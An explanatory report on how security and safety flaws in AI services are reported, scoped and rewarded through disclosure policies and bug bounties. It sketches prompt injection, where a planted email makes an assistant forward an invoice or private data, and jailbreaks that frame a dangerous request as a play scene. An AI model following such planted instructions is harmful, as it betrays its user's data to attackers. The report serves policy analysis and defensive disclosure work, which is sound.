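# Reporting and rewarding security flaws in AI services used by hundreds of millions of people

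## How security flaws are reported and fixed

Companies that run large AI services, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude), invite outsiders to report security flaws and pay for some reports. They adopted the practice from ordinary software security because people other than a program's developers can usually find flaws in it too. Someone who finds a flaw can report it, publish it, sell it, use it or forget about it. Under the usual arrangement, coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), the finder tells the developer privately, and the public learns of the flaw only after it is fixed or an agreed time has passed. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University, has relayed such reports between finders and companies since 1988. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* reduces the process to two questions, what to do with the information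 and who else needs it, which everyone involved keeps asking until no further action is needed and everyone who needs the information has it.

### One flaw from discovery to fix

Suppose a chat service lets people attach files to their conversations and stores each file under a number. A student named Mira has two accounts. She logs in to one and requests a file by its number. She uploaded that file from her other account, but the service still sends it. The software checks that she is logged in but not that the file belongs to the account she is using.

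Mira is now a *finder*, and she has found a *flaw*. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a design for a shared reporting form, defines a flaw broadly as any conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a policy, written or unwritten, on the safety or security of an AI system or on its other undesirable effects. Her flaw is also a *vulnerability*, a narrower term, because an attacker could use it to break a security property, in this case the confidentiality of other people's files. An *exploit* is a working method or program for doing so, such as a script that requests one file number after another and saves whatever comes back. Mira does not need that script to prove that the flaw exists, and the usual rules forbid her to run it. The vulnerability is a *zero-day* until the developer fixes the missing check, even if the developer already knows about it.

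Next she has to find out where to send her report. Many companies keep a small text file called security.txt at a standard address on their websites. In April 2025 OpenAI's file listed an email address, a policy and a page on Bugcrowd, a *bounty platform*, which is a firm that takes in reports for many companies. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, consulted 49 experts and found that many AI researchers did not know about the channels that OpenAI and Anthropic offer. Developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of problem, which adds to the confusion, and some people post what they found on social media instead.

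Mira's report then goes through *triage*, in which staff at the platform or the developer try to reproduce the fault, check whether somebody has already reported it and decide how urgent it is. OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge a report within three business days. Some reports fail at this point because they are too vague to reproduce or because the developer already knows about the problem. Google pays only the first person to report a flaw. Mira therefore has a better chance if she reports quickly and gives the exact steps and the time of her test.

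The developer's engineers add the missing check. Mira tries again with her two accounts and confirms that she can no longer get the file. She may now receive money, public credit and permission to publish. In its November 2025 bounty rules, OpenAI asked finders to keep details confidential until its security team authorised their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days.

Instead of going to the developer, Mira could have gone to a *broker*, which buys exploits and resells them, mostly to governments. Google typically refuses to pay for a flaw reported through a broker, reasoning that the finder has told third parties about it for purposes other than fixing it. If the developer had never answered, or had disputed the finding, she could have turned to a *coordinator* such as CERT/CC. Coordinators matter most when one flaw affects several companies. If the missing check had been in storage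 software shared by ten chat services, someone would have had to contact all ten and agree on a disclosure date with them.

AI has also produced flaws that there is no obvious person or organization to report to. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, first published in 2017 and still being revised online, gives the example of a warning about classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. An attacker can craft inputs that such classifiers mislabel. The inventors of gradient descent do not run the affected systems, and nobody has a list of the people who do.

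The users whose files were exposed have played no part in reporting or fixing the flaw. They learn about it if the developer tells them or Mira publishes it.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Mira's flaw could have occurred in any web service. Other flaws exist only because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker targets a user by planting text that the system follows as if the user had written it. For example, someone sends the user an email containing a line that tells the assistant to forward the latest invoice to a stranger. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the assistant forwards the invoice. In a *jailbreak*, the user writes an input that gets the model to produce something its safeguards should block, for example by presenting a request for dangerous instructions as a scene in a play.

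Developers handle reports of security flaws and model safety issues differently. OpenAI excluded jailbreaks from its security bounty because it said model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It has since opened a second programme, described in its *Safety Bug Bounty*, for abuse and safety risks that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*, that programme covers cases in which an attacker's text hijacks an agent, an AI system that acts on a user's behalf. OpenAI's staff can move reports between the programmes, so someone who picks the wrong one need not start again. People disagree about where the line between the two programmes should be.

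### A policy and a bounty

A *disclosure policy* sets out where finders can report flaws, what they may test, and what the developer will do in return. It often includes *safe harbour*, a promise that finders who follow the rules won't face legal action or account restrictions. A *bug bounty* adds payments to finders. When OpenAI announced its first bounty, it presented the payments as an addition to disclosure commitments it had already made. Under a disclosure policy alone, Mira would have got the same fix and perhaps her name on a page of thanks, but no payment.

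Many AI companies have neither a bounty nor a disclosure policy. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for published rules on reporting flaws at 264 AI vendors. They counted a document as a bounty if it offered money, as a disclosure policy if it set out scope and rules, and as a bare contact if it held little more than an address. They found no channel for 96 of the vendors, or 36%, and only 18% mentioned AI-specific problems. The sample includes makers of small applications and data tools as well as large model developers, so the 36% overstates the gap for the typical user of a well-known chat service.

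### How the practice grew

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in a long-running dispute between some security researchers and software companies over when to publish flaws. The researchers wanted to publish every flaw immediately. They argued that users have a right to know what they are running, and that a company that can keep a flaw quiet has little reason to hurry. Bugtraq, a public mailing list founded in 1993, became a forum for this view. Software companies replied that publishing a flaw without a fix helps attackers first. CERT/CC, whose staff mediate between researchers and companies, accepts both arguments.

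The compromise took a long time to settle. As late as 2004, CERT/CC caused controversy by advising people to use a different browser while the most popular one had an unfixed vulnerability. Most researchers and makers of conventional software have since agreed to give the company some time to fix a flaw before it is published. Newcomers tend to repeat the argument, and CERT/CC's staff say companies receiving their first reports go through something like the stages of grief, with denial and anger before acceptance.

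The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which dates from 1999, gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability a number and a short record, so that a finder, a developer and a hospital's IT department can be sure they mean the same flaw. Approved organisations assign the numbers under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). Many of these organisations, including OpenAI, supply the affected products and get the first opportunity to number flaws in their own software.

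Bounties began with installed software. In 1995, Netscape offered money for bugs in a test version of its browser. Google has paid for flaws in its web services since November 2010. This was a big step because Google was inviting strangers to probe machines that were serving its users.

Two international standards describe the practice. ISO/IEC 29147 covers disclosure, which is how a company receives reports and publishes advisories. ISO/IEC 30111 covers handling, which is the work done inside the company between receiving a report and publishing an advisory. CERT/CC adapts the 2019 edition of the handling standard into a sequence of discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. Public awareness comes before deployment because customers have to hear about a patch before they can install it.

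### What changes when the developer runs the software

A chat service is mostly *hosted* software. It runs on the developer's machines, and users reach it through a browser or an app. The developer both writes and deploys the fix, so deployment no longer depends on the public knowing about the flaw, and the public may never learn of it.

Fixes to a hosted service can reach users faster than fixes to installed software. When a maker of installed software releases a patch, attackers can study it to learn what was wrong before every customer has applied it. When Mira's developer adds the missing check, every user has it at once. Security Point Break (2026) describes how Microsoft repaired eight critical flaws in its cloud services in May 2026 without customers having to do anything. But CERT/CC notes that many websites still lack the means to make changes quickly, and the apps that a developer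 distributes to phones and computers still need to be updated on each device. A jailbreak may also have no clean fix to deploy.

Users have less control over a chat service than over a program they have installed. They can examine an installed program, postpone an update, or switch off a risky feature until a patch arrives. With a chat service, they can disconnect an email account or stop using the service, but they have no reason to do either unless they know about a problem.

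Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) explains that a 2019 rule allowed CVE numbers for cloud vulnerabilities only when customers or other companies had to act. Cloud providers generally did not disclose the rest, reasoning that customers with nothing to install did not need to know. Wiz's *Increasing transparency in cloud security* traces the change in this practice to early 2024, when a US government review board reported on an intrusion into Microsoft's hosted email and urged providers to develop norms for disclosing cloud vulnerabilities. The CVE Program then widened its rules. In *Toward greater transparency* (2024), Microsoft committed to assigning CVE numbers to critical cloud vulnerabilities whether or not customers had to act. Google Cloud later made the same commitment, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*.

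OpenAI has not gone so far. Its policy of November 2025 is to assign numbers for software that it distributes and, in general, not for "server-side issues", which is what Mira found. This is in tension with the CVE Program's current rules, which say that an organisation should disclose and number a vulnerability that could cause significant harm, and must not base its decision solely on whether the product is a cloud or AI product. "Should" marks a recommendation, however, and the supplier is the first to judge what counts as significant. If a flaw is public and its supplier has declined to number it or has not responded within 72 hours, a supervising body in the programme must decide whether the vulnerability is real and, if so, have another organisation number it. But a finder who wants to stay within OpenAI's bounty rules needs OpenAI's permission to publish, so in practice the company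 has a large say in whether a repaired flaw is publicly recorded.

The developer also holds most of the evidence about attacks. Every request to a hosted service passes through the developer's machines, so its engineers can search their logs for accounts that fetched other people's files before the fix. Mira cannot do this, because she was limited to testing her own accounts. The search may miss attacks if the logs go back only a few weeks or lack the necessary detail. A prompt injection can be harder to spot, because the log shows an assistant using the user's own mailbox with the user's permission. With installed software, the traces are on customers' machines, where customers can look for them but the developer cannot. ChatGPT's users have to rely on OpenAI to check the logs and tell them what it found.

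### How many people depend on one fix

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). On 2 December 2026, OpenAI put the number above 1.2 billion, with more than 100 million people paying, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). A flaw affecting one in a million of those weekly users would reach about 1,200 people. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* reports a billion monthly users for Google's Gemini app and more than a billion for Meta AI, though monthly counts are not directly comparable with OpenAI's weekly one.

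Much of this use is at work. OpenAI counted more than 9 million paying business users in February 2026, and by July business clients brought in 40% of its revenue, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026). The December total combines consumer and business plans and does not count government users separately.

The accounts also give access to more than they used to. ChatGPT can run code in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment on OpenAI's machines. Since September 2026 OpenAI has also offered agents called dots, which stay on all the time and act without a prompt. A dot can watch a user's Google, Microsoft or iCloud email and calendar, browse the web on its own remote computer and, with permission, sign in to websites using stored passwords. According to Mediasat, the user confirms every payment a dot makes, and OpenAI switches dots on by default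 for organisations on its Enterprise plan. Mira's flaw exposed files that people had chosen to upload, but a comparable flaw in a dot could expose a whole mailbox. Anyone who knows the user's email address can also send messages for the dot to read.

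## Which faults in an AI service count as reportable

Developers do not treat every fault as a security flaw. If ChatGPT shows one customer another customer's conversation, OpenAI wants the report sent to its security bounty program and may pay for it. It asks users to report a wrong train departure time on a feedback form instead, and pays nothing for the report. Finders and developers disagree mostly about cases in between, such as when a user talks a chatbot into giving dangerous advice.

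### Flaw, hazard, incident and vulnerability

Longpre and colleagues define both *hazard* and *vulnerability* as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers use *hazard*, while security professionals use *vulnerability* for threats to software. An *incident* is a real-world event that has already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy. *Flaw* is the broadest term, covering problems with or without an attacker, whether or not anyone has been harmed yet.

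Mira's missing check was a flaw, a vulnerability and a hazard from the day an engineer shipped the code. The first time somebody used it to read another person's file would have been an incident. These terms do not always apply together. If a chatbot gives a user the wrong dose for a medicine, and the user takes it and falls ill, that is an incident, and whatever made the model produce the answer was a hazard, even though there was no attacker and the service kept everyone's data private.

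The CVE Program defines a vulnerability more narrowly, as a weakness that someone can exploit, with a bad effect on confidentiality (who can read the data), integrity (who can change it) or availability (whether the service works). Many reports of bias in AI systems do not meet this definition. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) therefore proposed using "flaw" for any unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. Mira's missing check is not a flaw in this sense, because the model did nothing unexpected, but it is a flaw under Longpre and colleagues' definition, which also covers the reports of bias.

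### Whether learned behaviour needs its own rules

Some security specialists hold that only the result matters. An attacker can steal customer records by typing a database command into a badly written web form, or by planting a sentence that misleads a language model. The customers lose the same records either way, and the developer should want to hear about both faults. On this *outcome view*, a developer adds its AI products to the list of things that finders may test and leaves the rest of its policy unchanged. Piao and colleagues support this view by comparing chatbots with spell-checkers. People expect a chatbot to refuse to write an abusive letter, though they don't expect a spell-checker to stop correcting the spelling in one. On the outcome view, AI brings this higher expectation rather than a new kind of security.

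The bodies that catalogue vulnerabilities mostly take this approach. Their common list of software weaknesses has an entry for prompt injection, and in late 2026 CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page run by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, showed 29 numbered vulnerabilities under it. A working group of the CVE Board reported that the flaw is usually in the products built on a model, not in the model. NVIDIA, which sells AI hardware and software, makes the same case in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*.

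Google's early experience also gives the outcome view some support. According to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, the company received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products in the first year, and about one in six led a product team to make a change, a rate similar to that of Google's other bounties. But Google had excluded jailbreaks beforehand, so the comparison does not show whether reports of jailbreaks would have been as useful.

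Cattell and colleagues take the opposite position, that faults in learned behaviour need separate rules. Ordinary software either has a given check or lacks it, but a learned model is expected to be wrong some of the time. In their example, a report that a spam filter let one unwanted message through is nearly worthless, because every filter misses some, and even thousands of missed messages may only add to the next round of training data. A report of an easy way to get any message past the filter is very valuable. They propose that developers judge mistakes in bulk, using statistics, except for the few that are unacceptable even once.

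Repairs differ too, because engineers may have to retrain the model, change its architecture or redefine its purpose. Users of a hosted model usually cannot see which version they are using, so an outsider cannot rerun the old test once the developer has changed the model.

The catalogues have treated some of these faults inconsistently. Researchers found weaknesses in two security products that relied on learned models. The flaw in Proofpoint's product has a CVE number, but the flaw in Cylance's, which let malicious software get past the detector, received only a note from CERT/CC.

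### Four cases under Google's and OpenAI's rules

In October 2023, Google sorted attacks on its AI products into those in scope and those out of scope for reporting (Google, 2023). In October 2025 it moved these criteria into a dedicated AI Vulnerability Reward Program. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* describes eight categories in the new programme, the most serious being attacks that change a victim's account or data. OpenAI instead splits reports between a security bounty and, since 25 March 2026, a Safety Bug Bounty.

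Suppose a customer opens a chat service and finds another customer's conversations in the sidebar. Google and OpenAI both accept reports of this fault. Google's general bounty covers almost any of its web services that handles "reasonably sensitive user data". OpenAI (2026) sends reports of access to data beyond a user's permissions to its security bounty, even if the finder first files them under safety. The case is harder when a model recites a private conversation from its training data, because no access check has failed and the fault is entirely in what the model learned. Google accepted this too under its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which applied until October 2025, provided that the recovered text was sensitive and not public. The outcome view explains that decision well.

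OpenAI's safety programme covers a planted email that makes a user's assistant send private data to an attacker, provided that the hijack works reliably. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* lists the Atlas browser, the coding agent Codex and the connectors that link ChatGPT to other services among the products to test. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, any account used as a victim must be a test account that the finder owns.

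Press reports seem to conflict on whether Google's rules cover the planted email. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the new programme excludes prompt injections, while TechRadar reports that it includes them. The term is used for two different things. Google excludes instructions that users type into their own sessions to get forbidden content. It accepts attacks that take someone else's data or alter someone else's account, which can be carried out with planted text. SQ Magazine gives the example of getting Gemini to summarise and send a user's private emails. Longpre and colleagues likewise count three of Google's four categories of prompt attack as in scope, with only content violations sent elsewhere.

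Companies treat a jailbreak that yields practical advice on making a biological weapon differently. Google has excluded jailbreaks from its bounty since 2023 and asks users to report them through the feedback buttons in its products. OpenAI excludes them from both of its public programmes, though it sometimes invites researchers to private campaigns on biological risks. It may make exceptions case by case for flaws that open a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps", but jailbreaks often lack such steps. The outcome view is little help here because the attacker has read nobody's data, altered nothing and left the service running, yet the result could be far worse than a leaked mailbox. This case is the best argument for separate rules. According to Piao and colleagues, Anthropic expanded its bounty to cover its models' safeguards because it believes they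 will improve with time and attention.

Neither company pays for reports of ordinary false answers, however confident. Google prefers the feedback button to a bounty report because the button records the model version and the user's context, which its safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we’re securing the AI frontier*).

The same false answer can become reportable if an attacker causes it. Under its earlier rules, Google accepted prompt injections into tools whose output people use to make decisions that directly affect the victims. A planted web page that makes an assistant give the wrong bank account number for a payment could qualify. Google also accepted wrong classifications when the model served as a security control and an attacker could reliably trigger the mistake. An example would be a spam filter that anyone can get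 past with the same trick.

### What 264 vendors accept

Google and OpenAI are unusual in explaining their choices at length. To find out what other companies do, Piao and colleagues took their 264 vendors from lists of products in nine AI categories by Gartner, a market research firm, counting each company once. They searched security.txt files, the main bounty platforms and the web, and collected one document for each of the 168 vendors that had a channel for reports.

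The researchers then divided what was written about AI by the 48 vendors that mentioned AI vulnerabilities into 422 passages, and labelled each by subject. Two of them independently labelled the same 100 passages and agreed far more often than chance would explain (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). One of the two labelled the rest.

The study sorts the vendors into three profiles. Forty-six are *proactive*, meaning they say which AI faults they want reported, or at least where to report them. This group includes Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, although OpenAI at the time offered only a separate, unpaid channel for model problems. Another 115 are *silent*, meaning they have a channel for reports but their policies do not mention AI. Silent vendors may still fix AI flaws. The maker of Cursor, a programming tool, has fixed a flaw that let a prompt injection run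 an attacker's code, although its policy does not mention AI vulnerabilities.

Of the remaining 103 vendors, classed as *restrictive*, only seven explicitly turn AI reports away. The other 96 are the companies with no reporting channel of any kind. The label is misleading for them, because a start-up that has never published a security contact may well accept a report about its chatbot if a finder can work out whom to write to.

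A vendor's reporting policy depends heavily on what it sells. Among companies that provide models, 48% mentioned AI faults and only 8% had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of data science and machine learning platforms that had no channel.

The researchers also counted 140 statements in the policies that put a particular kind of AI fault in or out of scope. The table lists six of these kinds and, for each, the share of statements that put it in scope, calculated from their counts.

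| Kind of fault | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (stealing a model or its details) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (a confident false answer) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Piao and colleagues give two acceptance rates for reports of harmful output, 45% and 42%, and two for hallucination, 17% and 14%. Their counts support 45% and 14%. The counts are so small that if one more vendor accepted reports of hallucinations, the rate would rise from 14% to 25%. The rates are also based on what vendors have written, and staff may be stricter or more generous when an actual report arrives.

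The ordering fits the outcome view. Vendors nearly always accept a fault they describe by the security property it breaks, such as who may read what. They disagree about faults they describe by technique, and they mostly reject faults that consist only of bad content. Vendors may prefer the outcome view partly out of self-interest, since it keeps out the reports that are hardest to act on and protects their own property. That protection may be why model extraction ranks so near the top.

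Piao and colleagues compared vendors' reporting policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database that involved vendors in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of these incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The 41% probably overstates these problems' share of all failures, because the database relies heavily on press coverage and a journalist can spot a chatbot's racist reply more easily than a data leak that the developer has quietly fixed. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that most vendors' security rules don't cover many of the faults users notice.

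Those rules are still changing. The earliest mention of AI that the researchers found was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. At least 20 vendors changed their AI rules in 2024, and more than 15 did so in the first eight months of 2025.

### Reasons for turning reports away

The vendors' most common reason for excluding an AI fault, given by eight of them, was that the finder had not shown enough impact. Seven said the model was behaving as expected, five said they could not reproduce such faults reliably, and two said they could not patch them. Google excludes jailbreaks because they usually affect only the session of the user who writes them.

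The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session holds for most jailbreaks. Someone who tricks a chatbot into swearing has harmed nobody, and OpenAI uses rude language as an example of what it will not reward. But the argument fails when the output is dangerous outside the conversation. A person who obtains working instructions for a pathogen and follows them harms people who may never have used the service. The argument also fails for false answers, where the user has attacked nothing and may be the one who gets hurt. Google makes the narrower point that its staff find it hard to assess how much harm a particular jailbreak could do. That is true, but a usable test for biological advice is how much someone could do with the answer that they could not have done with a search engine. Biologists would have to make that judgment, and a bounty's triage staff seldom includes them.

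Google and OpenAI also argue that jailbreaks have no proper fix. Google's bounty team wrote that any model may have an infinite number of them, and that preventing them all may be "completely infeasible". OpenAI says its safety bounty is for bug fixes, not general product improvements. But this argument applies equally to planted emails, and both companies pay for reports of those. Developers cannot guarantee that a language model will never follow planted text, but they can limit the damage when it does, for example by having the assistant ask the user before it sends anything. Similarly, a developer can block one method of jailbreaking even if others remain.

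Google's abuse programme has long paid for reports of ways to misuse features that Google wants to keep, because such features need protection against exploitation at scale. One example it gave was a technique for changing a business's rating on Google Maps with many fake reviews that Google's systems miss. A report that only identified one business with fake ratings earned no reward. Google could treat jailbreaks the same way, rewarding a method that defeats the safeguards across many requests but not a single bad answer.

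Duplicates are a better reason, and a serious one, not to pay for each jailbreak separately. Google pays only the first person to report a flaw, and its staff cannot easily tell whether two differently worded jailbreaks are the same flaw. If every new wording counted as a new flaw, finders could claim rewards for endless variations. But this is no reason to ignore the reports, and Google does ask for them.

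A fault in a language model is harder to reproduce than Mira's missing check, which failed every time. The same input can produce different answers, and the developer may have changed the model since the finder's test. Google's staff describe trying to repeat a reported fault and not knowing whether they were doing something wrong, the report was mistaken, or the fault appeared only "about once every hundred times". OpenAI deals with this problem by requiring that a hijack of a victim's agent work at least half the time to qualify for its safety bounty.

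That threshold excludes some very harmful attacks. Suppose a planted email hijacks an assistant on 1% of attempts, a rate chosen only for illustration. If it reaches the assistants of a million users, it hijacks about 10,000 of them but does not qualify. Another email that works half the time but can reach only 1,000 users qualifies, though it hijacks only about 500 assistants. Attackers can also try again. If each attempt is independent, someone who sends the same user 69 of the 1% emails has about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

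In OpenAI's defence, its staff need some way to tell a rare fault from a mistaken report. A tester who tries the 1% attack 100 times has a 37% chance of seeing nothing (0.99^100). Having a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once takes about 300 attempts, which would be tedious to do by hand for every report. The figure of 10,000 victims is also a high estimate, because spam filters would stop many of the emails and the developer might notice the attack before it finished. But if only a tenth of the emails got through, the attack would still hijack 1,000 people, twice as many as the attack that qualifies.

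OpenAI could instead ask the finder for a script that automates the test, along with the results, such as 10 successes in 1,000 attempts. Its staff could then rerun the test and weigh the success rate against the number of people the attack could reach. Google's abuse programme similarly rated an attack's probability and impact separately, so an unlikely attack with serious effects could still earn a reward. Google's probability rating, though, mainly reflected obstacles such as having to guess a victim's ID, rather than how often a model misbehaves.

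OpenAI's announcement does not specify how many times a finder must try an attack to show that it works at least half the time. Setting a number would help even if OpenAI kept that threshold. If an attack works exactly half the time, about 38% of finders who try it ten times will see it succeed fewer than five times.

The claim that a fault is expected behaviour is the hardest to judge. Skyscanner, for instance, describes some issues as "acceptable behavior from LLM models". Cattell and colleagues' spam filter example shows why this can be reasonable. Anyone who uses a chatbot should expect some false answers, and the developer learns very little from a report of one. But a developer that expects some errors need not accept every pattern of errors. If a finder showed that a chatbot got the maximum dose of a common medicine wrong nine times out of ten, the developer would learn something specific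 it could act on.

Whether a fault is reportable depends largely on who decides how the model should be expected to behave. At present the developer usually decides, often after the report has arrived. Cattell and colleagues propose that developers publish a model's purpose and limits in advance, so that finders can hold the developer to them. Because a developer could get round this by declaring every awkward use out of scope, they also propose that common uses count as in scope even if the developer did not foresee them, and that an independent panel settle disputes.

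Some cases would be hard for the panel to judge. Cattell and colleagues accept that a report of bias may rest on a biased selection of examples, and that outsiders may be unable to tell. A developer can also dismiss a sound report by saying that the errors are within the system's normal range. Neither outsiders nor the panel could check that claim unless the developer shared its data.

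## When a flaw should be made public

Mira, the student who could fetch files from her other account, has to decide whether to tell the developer, the public, both in turn, or nobody.

### Four choices

In coordinated disclosure, Mira tells the developer about the flaw first and publishes it after it is fixed or an agreed time has passed. Users get the fix before attackers can read about the flaw, and the public still learns of it. *5 reasons to strive for better disclosure processes* (2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, makes this case for open-source projects, where a public bug report can alert attackers before a fix is ready. It also describes five of the firm's own reports that became needlessly complicated because there was no proper process for handling them.

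Full disclosure means publishing a flaw immediately, so that everyone learns of it at the same time. The case for it is strongest when attackers are already using the flaw, because secrecy no longer keeps it from them, and users who know about it can disconnect an account or stop uploading files. Publication also puts pressure on the developer to fix the flaw.

Mira could instead report the flaw privately and never publish it. This makes most sense for a hosted service, because a fix protects every user as soon as the developer deploys it. After that, a public description might mainly help people who want to try the same trick on other chat services. But other developers would learn nothing from the mistake, and users might never hear that their files had been exposed.

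Silence is harder to defend, and the argument for it is weak for a hosted service, where customers don't install patches themselves. The argument is that a report leads to a patch, which attackers study to target customers who are slow to install it. If nobody else would have found the flaw, the report has made those customers less safe. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* explains that governments that keep flaws secret for spying rely on a similar assumption.

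### A private report with a deadline

Many finders report a flaw privately and set a date on which they will publish it, whether or not there is a fix. The best-known rules come from Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for vulnerabilities in other companies' software as well as Google's. Under the July 2025 version, a developer has 90 days to release a fix. If it does, the team publishes the details 30 days after the release, which gives users time to install the fix. Otherwise, the team publishes them on day 90.

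Suppose the team reports a flaw on 1 March. If the developer releases a fix on 1 April, the team publishes the details on 1 May. If there is no fix, it publishes them on 30 May. A developer that commits to shipping a fix within two weeks of 30 May can get a 14-day extension, but the team then publishes the details by 29 June.

When attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the 90-day deadline drops to seven days. If a developer says it will not fix a flaw, the team publishes the report with its own assessment of the developer's answer. The team reasons that a fault the developer does not treat as a security problem needs no secrecy. Google has granted exceptions in 10 of 2,103 cases, including the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

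The team introduced its 30-day wait after a fix in 2021 (Willis, 2021). In July 2025 it began a trial in which it also publicly names the developer and product, and gives the date the deadline expires, about a week after reporting each flaw. This notice contains no technical details. It is meant for companies that build on someone else's software and are often slow to pass on its fixes (Willis, 2025).

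The argument for deadlines for publishing a flaw depends on three claims: that someone else may find it while the developer is still working on a fix, that developers take longer when nobody presses them, and that publication helps users more than attackers.

### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about three years before Neel Mehta of Google and researchers at the Finnish firm Codenomicon found it independently within days of each other. Two studies published in 2017 estimated how often this kind of *rediscovery* happens, and their estimates differed widely.

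*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation report, examined more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016, using rare private records from a group of exploit developers it calls Busby. Over those 14 years, other people found and made public about 40% of the underlying vulnerabilities.

To get a rate for shorter periods, Ablon and Bogart treated the exploits as a stockpile whose owner regularly throws out the ones that have become public. The median share thrown out was 5.76% when the owner did this every 365 days and 0.87% when the owner did it every 90 days.

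*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity, that at least two different parties had reported to the same developer.

| Software | Period | Vulnerabilities | Reported more than once | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
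| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These are revised figures. The original abstract, reproduced in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*, put the rate at 15% to 20% within a year. The researchers then removed some of the Chrome duplicates after finding that they came from Google's automated testing system or from one person reporting the same bug twice.

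Most rediscovery in the revised data happened quickly. Within a month of the first report, a second party had reported 6.9% of the Chrome vulnerabilities and 13.9% of the Android ones. These rates are about 8 and 16 times the 90-day rate that Ablon and Bogart found.

Much of the difference probably comes from who was looking. Busby's researchers wanted vulnerabilities for private use, and may have searched in different places and used different methods than people who report what they find. The finders in the other study all reported to the same few developers and often used similar tools. Bug hunters also tend to converge on code where someone has just found a flaw.

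The studies also counted different events. The RAND data counted a rediscovery only if somebody found the vulnerability and made it public. Herr and colleagues counted a second report to the developer if it arrived before news of the fix, since few people report a flaw that everybody knows about. Poor records also hid some cases. OpenSSL's own list credits only Mehta with finding Heartbleed, so the bug's famous rediscovery is missing from the table.

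The gap is smaller than the headline figures suggest. Ablon and Bogart separately calculated that a quarter of 127 Busby exploits had become public within 1.51 years of discovery. At a steady rate, that is about 17% in the first year, three times the 5.76% usually quoted from the same report. The lower figure describes a stockpile of mixed ages, including vulnerabilities that had already stayed hidden for years, so the higher one is probably more relevant to someone who has just found a flaw.

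Neither study shows how often attackers find the same flaws, because attackers don't report what they find. The closest to direct evidence is a leak of exploits attributed to the US National Security Agency. Herr and colleagues note that one of five serious vulnerabilities in the leak had already been discovered in use and patched by the developer. That is 20%, but five cases are far too few to rely on.

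So someone else is unlikely to find any given flaw within 90 days, but the risk to a developer grows with the number of open reports. If 100 flaws stay unfixed for 90 days and each has an independent 0.87% chance of becoming public, there is a 58% chance that at least one does. At Chrome's one-month rediscovery rate, someone else would almost certainly find at least one of them. Rediscovery is therefore a better argument for a general rule about deadlines than for rushing any particular fix.

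The studies are nine years old and covered software that people install. Herr and colleagues point out that when a search tool is widely available, attackers are more likely to be using it too. If so, rates may have risen now that anyone can have an AI model search code for flaws. Mira's flaw was also much easier to find than most of Busby's. She read no code, and any curious user could have found it by changing a file number.

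### Whether a deadline makes developers faster

Rediscovery matters more if developers fix flaws more slowly than they could, and Google Project Zero says they did. Its researchers had earlier worked for over a decade under "coordinated disclosure", their term for letting the developer alone decide when a flaw is made public. They say many fixes took more than six months, and some never came.

After the team introduced deadlines, most fixes arrived on time. Of the 1,927 vulnerabilities it reported between February 2015 and July 2025, developers fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during the 14-day extension. The other 60 became public without a fix. The team also says that one developer's response time improved by 40% over seven years, and that another began releasing security updates twice as often.

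On day 90, 298 vulnerabilities were still open, and developers fixed 238 of them (80%) in the next two weeks. They would be unlikely to finish so many of the slowest repairs in that time by chance, so they seem to have planned their work around the deadline. This suggests that some fixes would have taken longer if the deadline had been later.

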